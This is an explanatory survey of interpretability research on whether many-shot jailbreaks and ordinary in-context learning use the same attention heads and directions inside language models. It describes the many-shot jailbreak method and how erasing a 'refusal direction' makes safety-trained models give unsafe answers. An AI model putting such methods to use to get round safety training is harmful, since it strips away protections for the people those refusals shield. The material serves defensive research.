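# Whether harmful and benign in-context learning run on separable internal mechanisms

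## What is the question, and what do its terms mean?

In-context learning is a change in a language model's behaviour that comes from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights (the numerical parameters that training sets). A language model is a neural network that continues text by predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. If the text contains several English words, each followed by its French translation, and then one more English word, the model will usually supply the French. Researchers call each example in the prompt a demonstration, or a shot. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) uses this translation example and reports that the effect was first shown in GPT-3, an OpenAI model. The translation prompts in the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), consisted of little more than a sentence, an equals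 sign and the same sentence in another language.

Companies train a raw text predictor further on conversations before releasing it as an assistant. The model learns partly by imitating good responses and partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards responses that people or other models prefer. Some of this is safety training, which teaches the model to refuse requests that would help someone do harm. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, describe the resulting models as ones that "obey benign requests but refuse harmful ones". They identified refusals by stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", but a response without these phrases may still contain nothing harmful, so they added a second score from a classifier that judges whether the response is unsafe. Studies that count missing refusals can therefore report different results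 from studies that count harmful answers, even for the same model.

A jailbreak is a way of getting round safety training. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) describes one that works through examples alone. The prompt contains a long run of invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful requests, followed by a new harmful request. Models normally still refuse after a handful of such exchanges, but many answer after hundreds. Prompts of this length became possible only as context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) grew, from about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023 to a million or more in some models by April 2024, according to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024).

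The translation prompt and the jailbreak prompt have the same form. Each gives a series of requests with responses, then a request without one, and the model continues the pattern. The question is whether the two also work alike inside the model. Anthropic's summary treats the jailbreak as a special case of in-context learning, and it is one under the definition above, since the examples change the behaviour while the weights stay fixed. But that definition concerns only behaviour, so the two prompts could still shift the model's output through different parts of the network, just as two programs can sort the same list by different algorithms.

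Anil and colleagues conjectured that harmful and benign in-context learning have similar mechanisms, partly because both effects grow with the number of examples along curves of the same mathematical shape. They noted that if the same circuits serve both, protecting a model against harmful examples may damage its ability to learn from harmless ones. Users rely on that ability to show a model the format, style or task they want, so Ackerman and Panickssery looked for training that would block the jailbreak without damaging that ability.

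Demonstrations with the same form can differ in content. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, compare two kinds of demonstration, one pairing an ordinary request with a helpful answer and the other pairing a harmful request with a helpful answer. Both show an assistant that complies, but only the harmful pair contradicts safety training. Ordinary pairs still changed compliance with harmful requests in three of the four models tested, lowering it in two and raising it slightly in the third, even though models comply with ordinary requests anyway. Translation examples differ from both kinds of pair because they specify a task that the model would not otherwise have performed at that point. "Benign demonstration" covers both translation pairs and ordinary helpful answers, so comparing harmful demonstrations with one may give a different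 result from comparing them with the other.

### The parts of a model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that processes text in a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, survey mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour, and their account of the anatomy is the usual one. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that runs to thousands of entries in a large model. Every layer then adds something to that vector. The running total at each token is the residual stream, and after layer L it equals

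h(L) = h(0) + the sum, over layers 1 to L, of (attention output + MLP output)

where h(0) is the token's starting vector. The formula leaves out a rescaling step, but it explains why researchers can study a model piece by piece: the final state is a sum, so they can ask what each term contributed.

For each token, an attention head computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors of that token and every earlier one. It converts the matches into weights that add up to one, then adds a weighted mixture of information from those tokens to the residual stream. In "Marie put the cup down because she", a head at "she" might place most of its weight on "Marie" and bring forward the information that the sentence is about a particular woman. A layer contains many heads operating in parallel, each with its own weights.

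MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers are the other kind. An MLP processes the vector at each token independently. It expands the vector into a larger set of units called neurons, applies a simple non-linear function to each, and compresses the result back to the original size. Barez and colleagues associate MLPs with transforming features and retrieving facts, and attention with moving information between positions.

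Since MLPs work on one token at a time, only attention can carry information from the demonstrations to the final request. Harmful and benign demonstrations must therefore both act through attention heads, and the open questions are which heads they use, what information those heads carry, and what later layers do with it. Well-studied candidates for ordinary in-context learning include induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, and the heads whose summed output forms a function vector, which can make a model perform a demonstrated task without the demonstrations.

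An activation is the vector of values that some part of the model produces on a particular input, such as the residual stream at the last token after layer 15. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for directions in the space of activations that correspond to concepts. For example, suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the direction (1, 0) stands for "this text is in French". The strength of the concept is the projection of the activation onto that direction, here 3. To erase the concept, a researcher subtracts 3 × (1, 0), which leaves (0, 4). In thousands of dimensions, the same subtraction is x − (x·r)r, where x is the activation and r is the direction scaled to length one.

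This picture is an approximation. Models may represent more concepts than they have dimensions, in which case the directions cannot all be perpendicular, and a push along one slightly affects others. Barez and colleagues also cite concepts that no single direction captures. They point out that researchers can find a direction that stops a model from refusing when removed and makes it refuse when added, without having found every form in which the model represents refusal.

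### Four tools, and what they can prove

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations to predict some property of the input. For example, a researcher might collect activations at one layer for French and English passages and train a linear classifier to tell the two languages apart. High accuracy on new passages shows that the language is readable from the activations at that layer, but not that the model uses this information. A powerful enough classifier may also construct the answer from incidental cues. To check for this, researchers train the same probe on randomly assigned labels; if it does nearly as well, its success on the real labels means little. A probe that still tells harmful requests from harmless ones after a hundred harmful demonstrations would therefore show that the distinction is still present somewhere in the model. Whether refusal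 depends on that representation is a causal question that the probe can't answer.

To ablate a component, a researcher sets its output to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and measures what changes. Suppose a model translates 90% of test words correctly from examples, but only 30% after one attention head is ablated. A common necessity score is one minus the ratio of accuracy after ablation to accuracy before, here 1 − 30/90, or about 0.67. The score means little until the researcher has also ablated randomly chosen heads and measured other abilities, because general damage to the model would also make it translate badly. A null result is even weaker evidence. Transformers often have redundant pathways that may compensate for the missing component, so an unchanged score does not prove that the component was unused.

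Activation patching moves an activation from one run of a model into another. For example, a researcher might run a model on "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", then repeat the French run, but at one layer replace the activation for "France" with the activation for "Italy" from the other run. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, that activation carried the identity of the country, and later layers used it. Researchers usually report how much of the gap between the two runs the patch closes. If the model's preference for Rome over Paris is −5 in the French run, +5 in the Italian run and +3 after the patch, the patch recovered 8 of 10 points. The method gives strong evidence about where information is located, but little about how earlier layers produced it. Because a whole activation holds many kinds of information at once, the one that mattered may not be the one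 the researcher had in mind. The natural way to study demonstrations with this method is to copy an activation from a run with examples into a run without them and see which behaviour transfers.

Steering adds a chosen vector to a model's activations while it runs. The most common method averages the activations over each of two contrasting sets of inputs and takes the difference. Arditi and colleagues built such a vector from harmful and harmless instructions, then added it while Gemma 7B IT, a small open model from Google, responded to a request for three physical benefits of yoga. The model refused, saying that yoga could be dangerous. This shows that the vector can cause refusal, but not whether a given prompt changes refusal through the same mechanism. Barez and colleagues warn that a steering vector may affect several features at once, or produce the intended behaviour through a mechanism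 the model does not ordinarily use. A vector that works in one model, or on one kind of text, may also fail on another.

### Four senses of "separable"

People who ask whether two behaviours are separable inside a model may have quite different things in mind:

- **Separable by component:** the heads and MLP layers that matter for one behaviour are not those that matter for the other.
- **Separable by direction:** the two behaviours correspond to different directions in activation space, whichever components produce them.
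- **Separable by intervention:** a researcher can impair either behaviour and leave the other intact.
- **Separable by training:** further training can weaken one behaviour without weakening the other.

Two habits can be separable in one sense but not in another. Suppose a model can learn from examples to write in French and to write in capital letters, and a single attention head supplies both signals, along two directions at right angles. The habits are not separable by component, because ablating the head removes both. They are separable by direction, and also by intervention, since a researcher can erase one direction from the head's output and keep the other. A study that only ablated heads would conclude that the habits were not separable at all.

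The French habit could instead depend on one group of late heads and the capitals habit on another, with no overlap, while both groups take their input from the same early head, which marks where each example ends. A researcher who examined only the most important late heads would see what look like two mechanisms, but damaging the early head would stop both habits. Whether the habits count as separable by component therefore depends on how far back in the model the researcher looks.

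An intervention can also impair one habit and spare the other when both use the same mechanism. If French and capitals depend on a single shared signal, but French needs it at full strength and capitals need only half, then cutting the signal by 40% removes the French and leaves the capitals. A stronger test is therefore a double dissociation, in which one intervention impairs French and spares capitals, and another impairs capitals and spares French. Weakening a shared signal cannot easily produce both results.

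Behaviour alone can suggest a double dissociation without establishing one. Dai and Patel began the responses in their demonstrations with a fixed phrase and found that some models copied the phrase while still refusing, whereas others complied without copying it. They conclude that different mechanisms govern copying a format and complying. They may well be right, but the two results come from different models, and a researcher would need to find both in the same model to show that it has two mechanisms.

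Separability by training is the sense that developers care about most, and the other three do not guarantee it. Fine-tuning adjusts very many weights together to reduce one error score. If a developer trains the made-up model to ignore capitals in its examples, the model may learn to rely less on all examples and lose its French as well, even if the two directions were clearly separate beforehand. Barez and colleagues note more generally that researchers may be unable to control a behaviour reliably even after they have located its mechanism and confirmed its causal role. A successful defence is also weak evidence about how the model worked before, because training on a suitable mixture of examples might teach the model to treat capitals and French differently when it previously did not.

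### Three candidate answers

The *shared machinery* answer is that harmful and benign demonstrations act through the same components in the same way. On this view, answering harmful requests is a pattern in the prompt like any other, and it overrides the model's tendency to refuse much as the French examples override its tendency to continue in English.

According to *separate refusal suppression*, harmful demonstrations work mainly through a distinct mechanism that weakens the model's refusal. On this view, the model already knows how to answer requests, so the examples don't need to teach it that, and the attention heads it uses to learn translation from examples play little part.

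The third possibility, *shared reading, separate refusal decision*, lies between the first two. The same heads gather information from every demonstration, whatever its content, but a different stage of the model combines that information with the new request and determines whether the model refuses. Harmful demonstrations would then be read by the same heads as translation examples and have their special effect at a later stage.

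In principle, two interventions are enough to tell the three apart. In the first, the researcher uses only benign tasks to find the components that ordinary in-context learning depends on, disables them, and then tries harmful demonstrations. In the second, the researcher takes the components that carry the refusal decision, replaces their activations with those from a run on the same request without demonstrations, and then checks both refusal and performance on benign tasks learned from examples.

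| Candidate answer | Disable what benign learning depends on | Reset the refusal stage to its no-examples state |
|---|---|---|
| Shared machinery | Benign learning and the jailbreak weaken together | Refusal does not return, or returns only at the cost of benign learning |
| Separate refusal suppression | Benign learning fails; harmful examples still wear down refusal | Refusal returns; benign learning survives |
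| Shared reading, separate refusal decision | Benign learning and the jailbreak weaken together | Refusal returns; benign learning survives |

Only separate refusal suppression predicts, in the middle column, that a model that can no longer learn a translation task from examples should still be led by harmful examples to comply with harmful requests. Only shared machinery predicts, in the right-hand column, that no reset should restore refusal without impairing benign in-context learning. Shared reading with a separate decision is the only answer that predicts both that the first intervention should damage both kinds of learning and that the second should restore refusal while leaving benign learning intact.

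Real results will be less tidy than the table. Ablation may leave a backup pathway running, in which case harmful examples could keep their effect under any of the three answers. Ablation may also damage the model so badly that it neither refuses nor answers, so the researcher has to check that the model still handles plain requests without examples. If ablation removes all of the benign learning but only two thirds of the jailbreak's strength, that would point to a mixture of shared and separate mechanisms. The answer may also differ between models, or between five demonstrations and five hundred.

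## How does ordinary in-context learning work inside a model?

There are two main accounts of ordinary in-context learning. In the first, attention heads copy by matching the current point in the prompt with an earlier one and repeating what came next. In the second, the model compresses the demonstrations into a single vector that represents the task, and later layers use that vector. Researchers developed the copying account first, in models small enough to analyze in detail.

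### The induction circuit

Take the text "Ada Lovelace wrote to Babbage and Ada", and suppose that each word is one token. A model will probably continue with "Lovelace", and it would do the same with an invented surname. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, trace this behaviour to two attention heads in different layers:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head copies information from each token into the one after it. The residual stream at "Lovelace" now records that the preceding token was "Ada".
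2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Ada" computes a query that matches tokens whose predecessor was "Ada". "Lovelace" carries that record in its key, so it receives most of the attention weight.
3. The induction head copies the identity of "Lovelace" to the final position, which raises the probability of "Lovelace" as the next token.

A single attention head can't do this alone, because it scores a pair of positions using only the vectors at those positions, and the vector at "Lovelace" initially contains no information about its neighbour. An earlier head has to add that information before a later head can use it in a key, which Olsson and colleagues call K-composition. A one-layer transformer therefore has no induction heads.

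The circuit works for any pair of tokens A and B, so researchers usually write it as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. To find induction heads, they feed a model a random sequence of tokens twice and look for heads that, in the second copy, attend to whatever followed the current token in the first. Exact copying would not be enough for most in-context learning, since a new question rarely repeats an old one. Olsson and colleagues therefore hypothesised a looser version, in which the earlier pair only resembles the current one. In a prompt that lists film reviews with their labels, the colon after the last review resembles the colons after the earlier ones, and a head that attends to what followed those colons will find the labels. Such a head can also cause errors, as "false induction heads" do when they copy wrong labels.

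Olsson and colleagues give six arguments that induction heads supply most in-context learning:

1. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed in a narrow window early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and the ability to use context improved abruptly in the same window.
2. The researchers altered the architecture so that each head's key mixed the current token with the previous one, which lets a single layer perform induction. One-layer models then gained the ability that they normally lack, and deeper models gained it earlier.
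3. Ablating induction heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. In small models without MLP layers, nearly all of it came from these heads.
4. In a model with 13 billion parameters, some heads that passed the random-token test also did more abstract work. One matched words across English, French and German. Another picked out earlier lines built on the same template as the current line, and placed about 65% of its attention correctly.
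5. For very small models, the researchers could read the circuit off the weights and explain why it must help.
6. Large models went through the same changes in training as small ones, so the same explanation may hold for them.

Olsson and colleagues graded these arguments, which vary in strength. They had no ablations for their full-scale models, and they rated the claim that induction heads supply most in-context learning in large models as having medium support, all of it correlational. They also used an unusual measure of in-context learning, the difference between a model's prediction error on the 500th token of a text and on the 50th. This measure counts anything that makes later text easier to predict, including a character's name that has already appeared several times. The difference was about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error) for nearly every model, from two layers to 13 billion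 parameters. Few-shot accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly after a few demonstrations, usually rises a great deal with model size, so the two measures can hardly be tracking the same thing.

### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, asked whether a model first summarises its demonstrations and then applies the summary to the query. Their example is a prompt that pairs apple with red and lime with green, then gives corn and an arrow, to which a model answers "yellow". In formula form, if S is the set of demonstrations and x the query, the proposal is that

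output(S, x) = f(x; θ), with θ = A(S)

where A is the part of the computation that turns demonstrations into a vector θ, and f is the part that applies θ to the query. An ordinary run cannot test this, because the final token can attend to the demonstrations and the query at every layer. Hendel and colleagues separated the two parts by activation patching:

1. They ran the model on the demonstrations followed by a dummy query, such as "plum", and saved the residual stream at the final arrow after some layer L. This state is the task vector.
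2. They ran the model again on the real query and an arrow, with no demonstrations, and overwrote the state at the arrow after layer L with the saved one.
3. They compared the accuracy with that of a normal prompt with demonstrations, and with that of the query alone.

The experiment covered 18 tasks, including translation, antonyms and capitals of countries, in seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The patch worked best in a middle layer of the network. With it, the models kept about 80–90% of their normal accuracy, compared with 10–20% when given only the query.

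In a stricter test, Hendel and colleagues kept the demonstrations of one task in the prompt but inserted the vector of another, and the model mostly followed the vector. When the demonstrations turned verbs into the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, it followed the vector 77% and 78% of the time.

The tasks were simple, though, and every answer was a single token, whereas a demonstration in a many-shot jailbreak may contain a response of several paragraphs. Hendel and colleagues warn that complex cases may need more than one vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that an inserted task vector behaves like one representative demonstration. If so, a task vector could miss the added effect of showing the model hundreds of harmful examples instead of one.

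### Function vectors

A task vector is a whole residual-stream state, so it does not tell which components put the information there. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, started from individual attention heads. They collected prompts for a task such as antonyms, each with several word pairs and a final query, and averaged each head's output at the last token over those prompts. Call that average ā. Then they broke the prompts by shuffling the answers among the examples, so that the pairs no longer followed any rule. For each head a in turn, they ran the model on a broken prompt, replaced that head's output with ā, and measured how far the correct answer recovered:

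effect of a = P(correct answer | broken prompt, a replaced by ā) − P(correct answer | broken prompt)

If the model gives the correct antonym a probability of 0.10 on a broken prompt and 0.16 after the replacement, the effect for that prompt is 0.06. A head's function-vector score is the mean of this effect over many prompts and tasks. Todd and colleagues kept the heads with the highest scores, 10 of the 448 in GPT-J (an open model with 6 billion parameters) and 100 of the 5,120 in the largest Llama 2, or about 2% of the heads in each model. The function vector for a task is the sum of ā over the chosen heads.

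Todd and colleagues tested a function vector by adding it to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. On six tasks, with no demonstrations in the prompt, this raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% and that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 8.2% to 83.8%. They counted only questions that the model could answer with ten proper demonstrations, so these figures measure how much of ordinary in-context learning the vector recovers. Adding an average of the whole residual stream instead raised GPT-J's accuracy to only 9.5%, so the choice of heads mattered a great deal.

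The antonym vector worked in ordinary sentences too. Adding it to GPT-J at the end of a phrase such as 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means' made the model produce an antonym 67.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% without it.

A function vector seems to start a computation rather than contain its result. Its effect dropped sharply when Todd and colleagues added it in late layers, which suggests that the layers after the insertion point carry out the computation. They could also decode likely answer words from many function vectors, but a vector rebuilt from those words alone did not have the same effect.

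*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, a 2025 paper, found that the task vector and function vector methods extract similar representations, and that both work mainly when researchers take the vector from particular tokens, such as the colon just before an answer. A vector taken from another token may therefore do nothing even though the model has worked out the task.

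### Which heads matter more?

Induction heads and the heads behind function vectors could have turned out to be the same heads. The top heads that Todd and colleagues found in GPT-J attended mainly to the answers in the examples, much as induction heads do, though not all of them behaved like induction heads on other text with repeated tokens. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared the two kinds in twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B.

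Yin and Steinhardt gave every attention head two scores. For the induction score, they repeated a sequence of 50 random tokens and measured how much attention the head placed, at each token of the second copy, on the token that had followed it in the first copy. They normalised the result to lie between 0 and 1 and averaged it over 1,000 sequences. For the function-vector score, they used the score from Todd and colleagues, computed on prompts with ten demonstrations. In each model, they called the top 2% of heads by induction score induction heads, and the top 2% by function-vector score function-vector heads.

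In seven of the twelve models, no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. Function-vector heads also tended to be in slightly deeper layers.

Yet the scores were correlated. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score. The two groups can still have little overlap because each includes only the top 2% of heads. In Pythia 6.9B, that is about 20 of 1,024 heads. A head at the 92nd percentile ranks roughly 80th, well outside the group but far above a typical head. In the smallest Pythia model, which has 48 heads, the top 2% is a single head, so zero overlap there is very weak evidence that the two groups are distinct.

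The correlation also complicates ablation. Yin and Steinhardt replaced the outputs of 1% to 20% of heads with their averages and tested the models on 19 tasks they had not used for scoring. At first, removing induction heads did more damage than removing random heads but less than removing function-vector heads. The gap between induction and function-vector heads closed as the researchers removed more heads, but by then the two sets increasingly overlapped. They therefore repeated the experiment, sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads when they removed induction heads and the top 2% of induction heads when they removed function-vector heads.

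With exclusion, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still hurt it substantially, and the difference grew with model size. The two kinds of heads mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

Yin and Steinhardt attribute their disagreement with Olsson and colleagues mainly to how in-context learning was measured. Induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads for the difference in prediction error between the 50th and 500th tokens, except in the smaller models, whereas function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot accuracy. Earlier ablations had also attributed to induction heads performance losses that came from removing heads with both properties, and much of the early work used small models, where induction does matter more.

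Yin and Steinhardt's account of training suggests why the two kinds of head are related. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended with high function-vector scores had high induction scores earlier in training, and no head made the reverse change. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction is a stepping stone to the function-vector mechanism, although some function-vector heads had low induction scores throughout. They also consider whether function-vector heads perform both induction and something else, but find this hard to reconcile with the damage caused by removing function-vector heads that do little induction.

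Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In one task, Meta's Llama-3-8B had to label sequences of letters as repeating or random, using the meaningless labels "Foo" and "Bar". After ten demonstrations, its accuracy was 91.3%. Ablating the 1% of heads with the highest induction scores reduced accuracy to 59.7%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, while ablating random heads from the same layers reduced it only to 85.9%. When they left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier, accuracy fell to 65.3%, so the copying pattern itself mattered.

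That second experiment is good evidence, but it does not quite answer Yin and Steinhardt. Crosbie and Shutova did not control for function-vector scores, and a head that builds a function vector may gather its information through the same attention pattern. The tasks also differ. A model can get "Foo" and "Bar" only from the prompt, but it has already learned the antonym of "hot" in training, so a mechanism that copies labels should matter more in the letter task. Induction heads probably contribute to some few-shot tasks in large models, and function-vector heads seem to contribute to more of them.

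In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) added short snippets of copied random tokens to the training text of models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters. This reliably made induction heads more active, but did not consistently improve few-shot performance. Ablating the top 2% of induction heads still hurt the models more than ablating random heads, and it hurt models trained only on natural text the most. A head can therefore be active without the model depending on it. The same caution applies to heads that activate on harmful demonstrations.

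### Recognising a task and learning its mapping

A model that labels film reviews has to do two things, which both scores combine. It must recognise that the possible answers are "positive" and "negative" rather than, say, star ratings, and work out which label fits the review. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for the attention heads responsible for each.

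Their scores rely on the last step of the model's computation. Each token in the vocabulary has an output vector, and the model scores a token by multiplying that vector with the final residual stream. If a is a head's output at the last position and u(y) the output vector of label y, then

recognition score = the length of the part of a that lies in the space spanned by the label vectors

learning score = the average, over wrong labels w, of a·(u(correct) − u(w)), divided by the recognition score

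A head that raises "positive" and "negative" equally on every review helps the model recognise the task but not tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. A head scores highly on learning if it raises "positive" above "negative" when the review is favourable.

Yang and colleagues ablated the top 3% of each kind of head in Llama-3-8B, using prompts with eight demonstrations from seven classification datasets. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were valid labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy collapsed too. Without the learning heads, accuracy fell by about 30%, but the share of valid labels fell by only about 10%. This is only half of a double dissociation, because learning can fail while recognition survives, but a model that doesn't give a valid label can't give the correct one.

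They then altered the demonstrations. When they scrambled the letters of the example texts, so that no mapping was left to learn, ablating the learning heads barely affected performance, but ablating the recognition heads still severely reduced it. When they replaced the labels with arbitrary tokens such as 0 and 1, ablating the recognition heads had little effect, while ablating the learning heads reduced performance as much as usual. So the two kinds of head seem to have separate jobs, at least in classification. The result with arbitrary labels is harder to interpret, because either other heads recognise labels without a natural meaning or the model recognises them poorly to begin with.

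Induction heads resembled recognition heads. The top 10% of induction heads ranked, on average, within about the top 20% for recognition but only the top 50% for learning. Yin and Steinhardt's figures show that induction and function-vector scores are correlated but that few heads are both induction heads and function-vector heads, although Yang and colleagues cite their paper as finding a strong overlap.

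Which group of heads mattered more depended on whether the task had a fixed set of labels. Yang and colleagues summed the outputs of each group and added the resulting vector to prompts without demonstrations, as others had done with function vectors. In classification, the vector from the recognition heads restored most of the missing accuracy. When the model had to write a positive or negative film review instead, the vector from the learning heads worked better. Answers to harmful requests are also free text, so the review task is probably the better guide to them. However, the learning heads differed a good deal between datasets, while the recognition heads were largely the same. A researcher who identified learning heads on film reviews therefore could not assume that the same heads matter for harmful demonstrations.

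### The same task in another format

If a function vector encodes "give the antonym", it should be much the same whether the examples are open questions or multiple choice. Todd and colleagues found that their vectors worked across 20 templates, with an average accuracy of 40% without demonstrations, but those templates varied only the words and punctuation around the example pairs.

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, changed the format more radically. They tested four models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, on seven relations, such as antonym, cause and effect, and singular to plural. They presented each relation as open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple choice. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when the formats differed. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same kind of format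 had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle.

They also searched for heads whose outputs were similar whenever the relation was the same, regardless of format, and called the sum of these heads' outputs a concept vector. The top 20 heads on each criterion had at most four in common, and in one model they had none.

In one of their examples, the query was "salty", in a prompt that mixed antonyms with translation into French. A function vector from English open questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because multiple-choice answers begin with one. The vector from French prompts pushed the model towards French antonyms. Concept vectors from all three kinds of prompt raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points,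 though they had little effect unless the prompt already contained the relation. They can therefore strengthen a task but apparently can't start one.

Opiełka and colleagues also copied head outputs between formats, for example from open-ended questions into multiple-choice ones, and the same function-vector heads ranked highest. The heads that drive a task can thus be the same across formats while the vectors they write are almost unrelated, so two prompts may be separable by direction but not by component.

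This could mislead any comparison with harmful demonstrations, because those are usually conversations, while the benign tasks in these studies are mostly word pairs or short labelled texts. If a researcher extracted a vector from each and found them at right angles, the difference in format alone could explain the result. A fair comparison would need harmless conversations with the same layout and responses of similar length.

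### Which mechanism should the comparison use?

Ordinary in-context learning has no single mechanism to compare with the many-shot jailbreak. The groups of attention heads that these studies identify do different work and partly overlap, and which heads they include also depends on the selection method. Todd and colleagues chose heads by their causal effect on the answer, while *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks them by how much their output on a task differs from what one would expect based on ordinary text. The two lists only partly match.

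The choice of which heads to ablate can change the conclusion. Suppose a researcher ablates the induction heads of a large model and harmful demonstrations still weaken its refusals. If Yin and Steinhardt are right, most benign few-shot tasks would survive the same ablation, so the result would not show whether refusal suppression is a separate mechanism. Ablating function-vector heads would be a better test, provided the researcher also showed that benign tasks failed in the same model.

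That last condition matters because Hendel and colleagues, Todd and colleagues, and Yin and Steinhardt all studied raw text predictors, which have no trained refusals to weaken. Function-vector scores were also unusually low in Llama 2 7B, the one Llama model that Yin and Steinhardt tested, and they could not establish why. A list of heads from one model is therefore a poor guide to another, so researchers who study jailbreaks need to identify the heads in the safety-trained model itself.

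## How does a model come to refuse, and which parts carry the decision?

A chat model receives each request inside a template, a fixed pattern of tokens that marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. At the template tokens after the request, the model has processed everything the user wrote but has not started to answer, so Arditi and colleagues looked there for a direction in the residual stream that controls refusal.

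### The refusal direction

They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed a steering vector from the two sets for every layer l and every template position i after the instruction:

r(i, l) = mean activation on harmful instructions − mean activation on harmless instructions

The difference in means is the harmful average minus the harmless average. If the harmful average is (5, 2) and the harmless average is (1, 2), the difference is (4, 0). Features the two sets share, such as being short instructions in English, mostly cancel out, but the result keeps every difference between the sets, including differences of topic and vocabulary that may have nothing to do with refusal.

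A model with 32 layers and five template tokens after the instruction gives 160 candidate vectors. Arditi and colleagues tested all of them on a separate set of instructions. They kept the one that best prevented refusal when removed and caused refusal when added, while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

They then tested this vector on new instructions. When they erased its direction from the residual stream at every layer and token, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. Adding the vector only at the layer it came from made the models refuse harmless instructions. Both results held in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

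Removing the direction shows that refusal in these models depends on it, and adding it shows that it is enough to produce refusal. But Arditi and colleagues chose each direction from many candidates because it had these effects, so other directions might have them too. They describe the paper as closer to an existence proof than a careful study of how to extract the direction. They also don't settle what the direction represents, which could be "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal, or nothing with a simple name.

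### Several directions, one control

Later work found more than one direction that can control refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) used a gradient-based search to find "concept cones", each containing infinitely many such directions. This description comes from *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages that gives the result only in outline.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, also studied refusals that have little to do with safety, such as when a request is incomplete, requires an ability the model lacks, or treats the model as a person. They assembled eleven sets of prompts, including harmless ones that models wrongly refuse, and computed a difference-in-means direction for each set in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these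 directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and near 0 for a few pairs. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another. The paper's first version (Hawasly and Boughorbel, 2026) reports a similarity of 0.92 between the directions for hate speech and for help with crimes, but only 0.13 between a general safety direction and the one for incomplete requests.

Joad and colleagues then added each direction to the model's activations and measured refusals on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. They chose the prompts so that each model refused half of each group when no direction was added.

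| Source of the added direction | Gemma 2 9B: harmful / harmless refused | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 97% / 100% |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 98% / 97% | 92% / 90% | 97% / 100% |
| Incomplete requests | 92% / 94% | 65% / 70% | 50% / 47% |

Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as a single control that raises refusal of harmful and harmless prompts together. The agreement at these strengths is weaker evidence than it looks, because any intervention that makes a model refuse almost everything will produce similar figures. Their tests at lower strengths are better evidence, and the two refusal rates rose together there too, although the non-safety directions took effect more gradually. The exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen, which barely changed refusal rates.

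The directions did affect how the models refused. Adding the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while adding safety directions made the models mention harm and illegality. To explain this, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A small core of features was active in many kinds of refusal, and a larger set was active in only one or a few. If two directions both contain the core, they can increase refusal equally while their other features produce different wording.

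Removing directions gave less uniform results than adding them. Removing a safety direction ended most safety refusals, but the models still refused about 30–50% of the incomplete, ambiguous and otherwise unanswerable requests. On a test set that pooled all the categories, removing a direction taken from one category reversed at most 14% of Gemma's refusals, whereas removing one computed from all eleven reversed 81%. Joad and colleagues take this as evidence of a shared component plus others. However, removing Gemma's general safety direction reversed only 1.8% of refusals in the pooled test, which is hard to reconcile with the large drop in safety refusals unless the two sets of prompts differ a great deal. The evidence that a single control governs refusal is therefore stronger for adding directions than for removing them.

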